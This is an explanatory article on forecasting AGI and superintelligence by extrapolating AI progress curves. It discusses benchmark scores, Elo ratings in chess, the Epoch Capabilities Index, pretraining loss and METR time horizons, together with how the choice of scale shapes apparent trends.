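# Extrapolating AI progress curves from games, driving and benchmarks to superintelligence

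## From a rising score to a forecast of superintelligence

Researchers have long judged artificial intelligence (AI) by scores, such as how well a program plays chess or Go, how far a car drives before a human takes over, and how many exam questions a language model answers correctly. Most of these scores have risen. Forecasters plot them against time, extend the line, and estimate when machines will match people or far surpass them. The American historian Henry Adams reasoned in much the same way in 1904, with far poorer data. He based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal output doubled, and later applied it to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*.

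A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One of the best known, MMLU, is an examination in 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90 per cent. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020, and its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A progress curve plots the best performance against time. Extrapolation means extending a fitted curve beyond the dates or values in the data. Progress can also be measured in units other than percentages. Chess players use the Elo rating, a score of playing strength, and the evaluation group METR uses the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time.

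Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, while one that starts at 1 and adds 1 every year reaches 11. If a score is S today and has a doubling time of T years, it will be S × 2^(t/T) after t years and will reach a higher level L after T × log₂(L/S) years. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000, and exponential growth appears as a straight line.

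General intelligence is the ability to perform and learn a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that has this ability at about the human level. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains, which excludes a program such as AlphaGo that is superhuman at Go but can't do anything else. Authors set different thresholds for both terms. Sarma and colleagues count a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *From AGI to ASI*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as a system that performs like the median person on most cognitive tasks. Under its definition, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology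 of 2010.

### Four operations on a small data set

Every forecast from a progress curve has four steps: choosing a measure, fitting a curve to its past values, extending the curve, and finding the date when it crosses a threshold. Suppose, for example, that every January 1 a laboratory tests the best available program on sliding-block puzzles and records the length, in moves, of the longest puzzle the program solves half the time.

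| Year | Longest puzzle solved (moves) | Base-2 logarithm | Fitted curve (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 2.32 | 4.8 |
| 2022 | 9 | 3.17 | 9.7 |
| 2023 | 21 | 4.39 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 38 | 5.25 | 39.8 |
| 2025 | 82 | 6.36 | 80.3 |

The laboratory's choice of measure matters, because a score based on the share of a fixed set of puzzles solved could never have passed 100 per cent. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms, which gives 4.30 + 1.015 × (year − 2023). The slope is 1.015 doublings a year, or one doubling in just under twelve months. Extending the line requires no new data, but it assumes that the slope will hold. Suppose the threshold is the level of human experts, and that they can solve puzzles of 1,000 moves. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is 9.97, which the line reaches 5.6 years after the start of 2023, in the summer of 2028.

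If the laboratory has underrated the experts and they can manage 2,000 moves, the date slips by only one doubling time, to the summer of 2029. A forecast that assumes exponential growth is therefore not very sensitive to the threshold. The choice of curve matters far more. A straight line fitted to the raw scores instead of their logarithms climbs 18.3 moves a year and reaches 1,000 near the end of 2075. That line fits badly here, since it implies a negative score for 2021, but real data are often too noisy or too few to show so easily which curve is right.

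The same exponential line reaches a million moves in 2038, ten years after it passes the experts. But the largest puzzle in the data has 82 moves, and five observations between 5 and 82 moves give very little information about puzzles twelve thousand times as long.

### The argument in four premises

To get from a curve of this kind to superintelligence, a forecaster needs four premises.

1. The best score on some measure has grown steadily.
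2. The growth will continue, at a similar pace, for as long as the forecast requires.
3. A certain score on the measure means general ability at the human level.
4. Growth continues past that score, far enough to amount to superintelligence.

If all four premises hold, superintelligence arrives at about the date where the extended curve reaches the required height. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about 41 per cent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is sympathetic to the conclusion but, as Fisher and Severini report, he made a "posthuman" future depend on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain.

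The evidence that a score has grown steadily is the record of past scores, and the main worry is that those scores may not be comparable. Test questions leak into the text on which developers train their models. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU 57 per cent of the time, which Sarma and colleagues cite as a sign of possible exposure to the test. Developers also tend to report higher scores than outside evaluators obtain.

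Past scores alone cannot show that growth will continue, so a forecaster also has to look at the computing power, money, research effort and data that drive it. Some of these have grown steadily. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Others may run short. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models would use up the stock of good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. It also helps to check how accurate earlier extrapolations in similar fields were.

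Whether a given score means general ability depends on what the test measures, and can't be settled with more data on the trend. Seeing how high-scoring systems do on work unlike the test helps. AI abilities are uneven, strong in one field and weak in a related one, so intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80 per cent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what makes up the other 20 per cent.

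Evidence that AI can grow beyond the human level comes from games, where programs overtook the best players, and from theory. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, since people can copy digital systems exactly and run them faster on better hardware. They are much less sure of the pace, and hold that nobody can give a definitive answer. Exponential growth in computing would yield exponential growth in ability if ability grows in proportion to computing, but only linear growth if each further gain in ability needs exponentially more computing.

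### "Straight lines on a graph"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, is probably the best-known recent version of the whole argument. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner from its research staff that April, and he launched the essay together with an investment fund for AGI. He therefore has a financial interest in the subject. In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and says this only requires believing in "straight lines on a graph", not in science fiction.

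Aschenbrenner's lines show effective compute rather than test scores. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, scaled up to account for better algorithms. He estimates that computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about three), which together make a full order of magnitude, or a tenfold increase. He counts 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and expects another 3 to 6 in the four years to the end of 2027. His best guess for that period is about 5, or a factor of 100,000. The yearly rates alone would give 4, and the fifth requires the larger of the two computing clusters he considers, which would cost more than $100 billion. He adds further gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step or use a computer, but does not place them on the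 same scale.

He translates computing into ability by comparing the models with schoolchildren. He likens GPT-2, which could string together a few plausible sentences, to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil, and GPT-4, which outscored most high-school students on college entrance tests, to a smart high-schooler. By this reasoning, one more jump of the same size should lead to something like an expert who can work alone.

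This comparison is the weakest part of the case, which relies on it to support the premise that a certain level means human-level ability. Unlike effective compute, school ages have no unit when used to measure machine ability, so there is no way to check that the distance from high-schooler to expert equals the distance from preschooler to high-schooler, or that the same 100,000-fold increase in effective compute would cover it. Aschenbrenner calls the analogy highly imperfect and GPT-4 uneven. He also sets a narrower threshold, which is whether AI can do the job of an AI researcher, and grants that robotics may take longer.

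His best evidence is the speed at which benchmark scores rose. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the top score went from about 5 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent by the middle of 2022, far above what professional forecasters had expected, and to over 90 per cent by 2024. *Situational Awareness* presents this as a reason to trust trend lines, but the creators of MATH had also used one. They extrapolated from the relation between scores and model size, and concluded that larger models alone would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning if the trend continued. High scores came sooner than their extrapolation implied. Aschenbrenner's own short-range forecast was more accurate. In 2024 the best model scored about 60 per cent on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, and specialists scored about 80. He expected models to catch up within a generation or two. Sarma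 and colleagues report that by early 2026 the leading models matched experts on the test's Diamond set.

Aschenbrenner bases the last step, to superintelligence, on AI automating its own research rather than on simply extending the line. The next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, builds on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Aschenbrenner supposes that the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would add another five orders of magnitude and produce another jump in capability. He concedes several bottlenecks and considers limited computing for experiments the most serious, but he still expects superintelligence by the end of the decade. He also says that his error bars are large and that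 progress could stall if training text runs out.

The end of 2027 is still a year away. By late 2026, AI systems had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They had also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues list both as things current models can do, though only at great expense. Such work is much closer to a researcher's job than an exam is, and it makes the date seem less far-fetched than it did in 2024.

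### Other methods, and the price of error

Trends appeal to forecasters because anyone can inspect the data, and because trends in computing, benchmark scores and task length can be checked against one another. Both essayists and research institutes use them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates investment, data, hardware and energy, then considers what AI might do in software, mathematics and biology.

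The oldest alternative is to ask experts. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate. Public forecasting platforms react faster. The Metaculus community's date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do, because its questions must be resolvable.

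A forecaster can also reason from the difficulty of the tasks. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts this with extrapolating from past capabilities. The forecaster starts from what the human brain does and what resources it uses, and asks how much training data exists in a field and how hard it is to tell a system whether it has succeeded. This can reveal obstacles, or areas where progress will be easy, before either appears in any curve. The method's weakness is that its inputs are uncertain, since estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude. No method has a track record on AGI. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing and investment as robust signals and specific dates as poor ones.

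Some earlier AI forecasts were far too early. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive advance in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such predictions to their sources, places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, though he finds that later writers often exaggerate it. Good called his date a guess and did not derive it from a fitted curve, so his error is evidence against confident forecasts in general more than against extrapolation. The disappointment also led to funding cuts. By the accounts Muehlhauser quotes, the United States cancelled its government funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and Britain later ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

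A false alarm today could do other kinds of damage. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that only large firms can afford to follow, and research that nobody starts, a loss no one can count. An alarm that comes too late could leave dangerous systems in use without safeguards. A larger response raises the stakes, and Aschenbrenner wants a very large one. Axios's 2024 summary of *Situational Awareness* lists among his conclusions that superintelligence will become America's most important national defence project.

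Many people infer that governments should plan for the earliest plausible date, since being unprepared is worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues object that, taken without limit, this reasoning would justify almost any expense. They think that which error to risk should depend on the decision being made. Security measures should assume the shorter timelines, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on employment, provided that governments have already built the programmes to deliver it, which takes years.

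## How the choice of scale makes progress look linear or exponential

The sliding-block puzzles had a natural unit, the move. Most measures of AI ability have none, so someone has to decide what counts as an equal step on the vertical axis. In chess, the shape of the progress curve depends heavily on that decision.

The Elo system converts the results of games into ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect, per game, a score of

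expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64 per cent. A lead of 200 points gives 76 per cent. At 400 points the expected score is 10/11, which means odds of 10 to 1. Only the difference enters the formula, so 2900 against 2800 is as uneven a match as 1300 against 1200.

### One chess record, three curves

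In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used the steady rise of chess programs' Elo ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing can produce much slower growth in performance. Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo was really exponential improvement. In his reply, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten grants that mathematics alone can't settle the matter. Exponentiating an Elo rating R gives a second rating, which he calls ExpElo. If ExpElo is defined as s = 10^(R/400), the formula above gives player A an expected score of s_A / (s_A + s_B) against player B. The ratio of two players' ExpElo ratings gives the same prediction as the difference between their Elo ratings, so no game result could favour one system over the other.

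The odds of winning double with every 120.4 Elo points gained (400 × log₁₀2). If the best program gains 37.6 points a year, its odds against any fixed opponent double about every 3.2 years. Felten puts the historical rate nearer 50 points a year, which would shorten the doubling time to 2.4 years. The table shows a program that starts at 2000 Elo and gains 37.6 points every year.

| Years | Elo rating | Winning odds against the original version | Expected score against it |
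|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2376 | 8.7 to 1 | 89.7% |
| 20 | 2752 | 76 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 30 | 3128 | 661 to 1 | 99.85% |
| 40 | 3504 | 5,754 to 1 | 99.98% |

The rating climbs in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score jumps and then flattens against its ceiling.

Felten thinks Elo is the natural scale for chess. Arpad Elo devised it long before this dispute over how to chart AI progress, chess officials adopted it, and the U.S. Chess Federation uses it to divide players into classes (master, expert, A, B, C and so on) that are each 200 points wide. One reader, Sami Liedes, replied that players can only be ordered from worse to better, and that any number attached to that ordering is arbitrary, as is the speed at which the number grows.

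Felten's argument shows what chess players find convenient, but not that the 200 points between class B and class A represent as much skill as the 200 between expert and master. Liedes goes too far, though, because Elo ratings support predictions that a bare ranking can't. If player A scores 64 per cent against player B, and B scores 64 per cent against player C, Elo predicts that A will score 76 per cent against C, and players can check this by playing. Winning odds are a real quantity, and the dispute is about whether they are what people mean by skill.

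Felten conceded that Liedes was arguably right about chess, but said that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Even in image recognition, the shape of progress depends on whether we measure errors or accuracy. Suppose a system gets 10 per cent of images wrong one year, 5 per cent the next and 2.5 per cent the year after. Its error rate halves every year, which is exponential progress, but its accuracy goes from 90 to 95 to 97.5 per cent, a smaller gain each year.

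### What an axis needs

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness runs from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond, but the step from 9 to 10 is far bigger than the step from 8 to 9, and any other increasing numbers would rank the minerals equally well. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal amounts, but the zero is set by convention. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero. An ordinal scale is enough to say that one system is better than another. Saying that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, and saying that a system is twice as good requires a ratio scale.

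One sceptic argued in 2026 that there is no good vertical axis for plotting AI capability. Inferring capability from a score takes two conversions, from the score to whatever the test measures and from that to the ability people care about. If both conversions roughly preserve order, the system with the higher score is probably more capable. The size of a gap in scores shows the size of the gap in capability only if both conversions are very nearly exact, and the sceptic denies that any current measure comes close.

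Raw benchmark scores are the clearest example of a poor scale for ability. A percentage has a true zero and equal steps only as a count of correct answers. If a test has forty easy questions, ten middling ones and fifty very hard ones, a steadily improving system will quickly reach 40 per cent, and its later pace will depend on how far apart in difficulty the remaining questions are. A score of zero also rarely means total inability, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent doesn't show that ability has doubled.

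Elo is a better measure of ability in games, because being good at a game is close to being likely to win it. Researchers can also compute Elo-style ratings for language models, for example from users' votes between two answers. But most work isn't a contest, so a model that beats another in 99 of 100 coding matches may be only slightly more useful to an employer if both write programs that run.

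### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most ambitious attempt at a general axis is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it combines many benchmarks by item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The central equation is

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. This is Elo's formula with the benchmark as the opponent and an added slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope governs how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model has to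 gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together from the table of scores, then rescales the result so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. The zero and the unit size are therefore conventions, as they are for Celsius, and calling GPT-5 "15 per cent more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet is meaningless. In the units of an earlier version, Epoch AI put the yearly gain of the best models at about 0.6. Epoch AI's *FAQ* does claim that the steps are equal, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

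That claim depends on the equation's link function, an S-shaped logistic curve that Epoch AI assumes rather than derives from the data. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50, 80 and 95 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The logistic curve converts the scores into steps of 1.39 and 1.56 units, so progress has sped up by 12 per cent. The normal curve, which statisticians also use for this purpose, gives steps of 0.84 and 0.80, a slowdown of 5 per cent. With the heavier-tailed Cauchy curve, the second step is 3.6 times the first.

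The problem is smaller in practice. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, where the logistic and normal curves are almost identical once rescaled, and using many benchmarks limits the influence of any one extreme score. A more troubling assumption is that all benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only in position and slope, because without it the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

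The best-known finding from the index is that progress sped up, which assumes that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI reports that growth in the best score accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40 per cent that October. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The sceptic points instead to the many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that benchmark developers released around the same time, which separate reasoning models from one another more sharply than older tests did. METR's task set similarly moves from very short actions to longer projects. If so, the scales of both measures may be distorted at about the same point, and their agreement does little to confirm that progress sped up.

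In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures sped up. The exception was based on WeirdML, which allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. That result fits either a real acceleration or a distortion in the index. Comparing companies is more informative. In a running thread called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break in the index came almost entirely from OpenAI, while the slope of Anthropic's line roughly doubled only in late 2025. If the index exaggerated gains above a certain score, both lines should have steepened on reaching it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already among the best models of mid-2024. A tilt towards reasoning tests could still have exaggerated OpenAI's gain,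 but the difference in timing makes it harder to attribute the whole break to the index.

### Prediction loss

Some researchers would rather avoid test questions altogether and measure how well a language model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so choosing between the two is like choosing between Elo and ExpElo.

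In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for developers. On OpenAI's test data, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent. Although the units are exact, nobody could have worked out from them that the second step would lead to new mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in a comment collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

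The loss curve also bends at a different time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Plotting perplexity instead of its logarithm would lower the ratio only to a little over six, because the values span a narrow range. Yet ECI and METR's own capability index show no break in 2026, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

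Rescaling can't remove this conflict. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Rescaling always gives equal values equal labels, so loss and the capability score must measure partly different things, rather than the same thing on two scales. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes this mainly to loss leaving out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

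### Time horizon

METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, which have a true zero, but its growth can still look linear or exponential depending on the scale. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 are four doublings, a sixteenfold increase. The straight line on the index chart and the steep exponential on the time-horizon chart therefore show largely the same progress, just as Elo and ExpElo do. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon first, so a straight line there means ordinary exponential growth in minutes, and an exponential fit means double-exponential growth.

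The sceptic thinks the logarithm of the time horizon is closer to ability than the number of minutes is, because the time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder. Treating every added minute as equal progress also gives odd results. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719. That is an increase of 1.3 doublings, but in minutes it is larger than all the progress in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

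Equal steps in the logarithm aren't quite equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs almost in a straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper's difficulty scale assumes a logistic curve too, but the flat stretch doesn't depend on it, because equally hard tasks would still have equal values on any other difficulty scale. The paper also estimates each system's ability directly. After rescaling, these abilities almost match the logarithms of METR's time horizons, so the logarithm is a good approximation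 over the whole range.

### Which claims survive

If AI capability could only be ranked, a forecaster could still say which of two systems is better and when a system first reached a given level. The forecaster could also measure how far one developer lags another in time. If one developer matches in March the score that another reached the previous December, it is three months behind on any scale that preserves the ranking.

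Whether progress is exponential depends on the scale, but changing the scale doesn't change a forecast's dates if the forecaster converts the curve along with the data. If a chess program rated 2800 gains 37.6 Elo points a year, a straight line in Elo puts it at 3200 after 10.6 years. In ExpElo, the same 400-point gain is a tenfold increase, or 3.32 doublings of 3.2 years each, which also takes 10.6 years. Someone who instead fits a straight line to the ExpElo values is making a different prediction, and later ratings will show which was right.

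Statements about how much better a system is depend on the choice of scale, and so, generally, do statements about acceleration. Stretching the axis can straighten any single curve that never falls. A speed-up stated in a definite unit is safer. If the time horizon's doubling time falls from eight months to four, task length is doubling twice as fast, whatever that means for intelligence. Errors in the human times used to measure task length also affect the doubling time fairly little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in these times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variant tried.

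### Hours and money

One response is to tie the axis to something people already value. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and money has a true zero and equal steps. This fully answers the objection for some questions. For example, a government that wants to know how much paid work machines will do needs a forecast in hours or wages, not on a scale of pure capability.

But a test score still needs converting into hours or money. METR's collection of research *Notes* includes a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. In another entry, Thomas Kwa considers Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive.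 The same change can be described as an eightfold rise in output or a more than twofold rise in productivity, and converting one to the other requires an assumed curve.

Both units also work less well beyond the human range, where they matter most for forecasting superintelligence. A task that no person can finish has no length in human hours. A price depends on how many others can supply the same thing, so it can fall while ability rises. For example, the chess program Stockfish is far stronger than any human player and is free to download.

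## Chess, Go and video games: the curves and the forecasts drawn from them

Chess has the longest progress curve in AI. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware at tournament speed and publishes their Elo ratings. Its records go back to 1984, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rests on almost 163,000 games. The copies most people see are less carefully sourced. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses figures that someone read off a video for the years up to 2019, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* took its figures from Wikipedia without verifying them.

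### A straight line with one step in it

Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) reports that the best computer chess rating rose smoothly by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. L. Stephen Coles had earlier estimated a gain of about 40 points a year since 1960. Faster hardware accounted for roughly half of the improvement, though the estimates are noisy.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace went on to lead, checked the chess record from 1984 to 2018 for sudden jumps. It extended past progress in a straight line and measured how far each new record rose above that line, in years of progress at the past rate. It found no jumps of ten years or more, the size it was looking for. The only smaller jump it thought worth noting came in 2008 and was worth about four years of progress, or some 200 points at 50 points a year.

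In 2008, the Swedish rating list SSDF moved some of its programs to a computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and at the same time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, which must have come from the new computer. But two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped when Deep Rybka 3 appeared. Grace concludes that the hardware and the new program both produced large gains, since the 120 points roughly match the difference between the SSDF's jump and those on the other lists.

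The step did little harm to long-range forecasts. An earlier version of Rybka led the list in 2006 with 2902 points. Extending the line from there at 50 points a year would have given a forecast of about 3600 for July 2020. The actual figure was 3558, a difference of only about one year's progress. Ratings rose above the line in 2008 and then grew more slowly, so a forecast for 2009 would have been much less accurate than the one for 2020.

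Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to above the highest human rating, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The period runs from 1957, when a program played at about 800 points, to 2006, when Rybka passed 2882, the highest rating any human has achieved (set by Magnus Carlsen in 2014). Programs gained an average of 43 points a year. The 800-point figure is uncertain because it comes from an unsourced chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

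Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AI should cross the range of human ability quickly. He thought the gap between an average person and Einstein was tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, so an AI that reached the average level might pass Einstein's almost at once. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, found this persuasive until he saw Grace's data on chess and other fields, where machines needed decades to go from mediocre to the best. Some of his readers suspected a selection effect, since people only bother to compare themselves with machines where both have a chance. Others replied that this explains why humans and machines so often look close in ability, but not why machines take so long to cross the human range. The reply seems right for chess, where the same record covers the whole of that range.

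### Forecasts of a computer champion

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997, 29 years after their deadline. A machine at beginner level in 1957 needed about 2,000 more rating points to match the champion, so their forecast implied a gain of 200 points a year, four or five times the rate programmers went on to achieve. But Simon and Newell had no curve to extrapolate, because programs had only just begun to play complete games.

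Around 1989, the inventor Ray Kurzweil noted that chess computers were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human rating hardly moved, and he predicted that computers would overtake the best human in 1998. He missed by one year. This is probably the best result simple curve-fitting has had in AI, and many people regarded the event he predicted as a test of machine intelligence.

The accuracy of Kurzweil's forecast depends on whether a machine had to win a match against the champion or earn a higher rating. His method compared ratings, and on the Swedish (SSDF) list the best program did not pass the best human until 2006, eight years after his date. Winning a six-game match by a single point is weak evidence of a higher rating, and AI Impacts declines to treat Deep Blue's victory as proof that it was stronger than Kasparov overall. Deep Blue was also a purpose-built supercomputer,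 while the SSDF tests programs on ordinary machines. IBM brought the match win forward by several years by paying for special hardware, which Kurzweil could not have predicted from the ratings of the 1980s. But at a rate of 45 points a year, misjudging the gap between machine and champion by 100 points would have moved his date by little more than two years.

### The ceiling on chess ratings

Neither forecast depended on where the curve would end. In his January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten argued that chess ratings have a maximum, the rating of a player who never makes a mistake, and that the best programs were already near it.

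Felten's argument starts from the error rate, the share of positions in which a player chooses a move that leads to a worse result than the best move would. Suppose Alice errs in 1 per cent of positions and each side makes fifty moves in a game. She makes one error every two games on average, which Felten simplifies to half her games being free of errors. In those games she matches a perfect opponent and earns half the points on average. At worst she loses all the others, so she scores at least 25 per cent. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 25 per cent is rated 191 points below the opponent, so Alice can be no more than about 200 points below perfection.

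If errors are independent, the share of error-free games is 0.99^50, or 60.5 per cent, a little higher than Felten's half. For any share p of error-free games, the minimum score is p/2 and the largest possible Elo gap is 400 × log₁₀(2/p − 1).

| Error rate per move | Games without an error | Minimum score against perfect play | Largest gap to perfect play (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 559 |
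| 2% | 36.4% | 18.2% | 261 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 30.3% | 145 |
| 0.5% | 77.8% | 38.9% | 78 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 47.6% | 17 |

Cutting a player's error rate from 5 to 2 per cent raises their Elo rating by up to 298 points, but cutting it from 0.1 per cent to zero raises it by no more than 17. Switching to ExpElo, the exponential version of the scale, wouldn't remove this limit, because a player still can't be better than perfect.

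Felten based his estimate of the ceiling on research by the computer scientist Ken Regan, which gave perfect play a rating of around 3600. The best conventional program, Stockfish, was rated about 3400, and DeepMind's new AlphaZero perhaps 3500. At that rating, AlphaZero would score about 36 per cent against a perfect player, which implies that it would play about 72 per cent of its games without error and make a mistake on roughly one move in 150. At the historical pace of 50 points a year, programs would gain the remaining 100 points in two years. Felten expected the curve to flatten within a few years.

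The existence of a ceiling is hard to dispute, although AI Impacts wrote two years later that it knew of no particular upper bound. The ceiling's height is less certain, because the calculation assumes that Alice errs as rarely against a perfect opponent as against her usual ones. A perfect opponent might steer her into positions she finds harder. If her error rate doubled to 2 per cent, the largest gap would grow from 145 to 261 points. One of Felten's readers, a correspondence chess master, thought AlphaZero's new style of play showed that earlier programs had been further from perfection than people believed. He proposed checking this directly by switching off a program's access to tablebases and counting its mistakes in the positions they cover. Tablebases contain the correct result for every position with seven pieces or fewer.

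### Chess ratings since 2018

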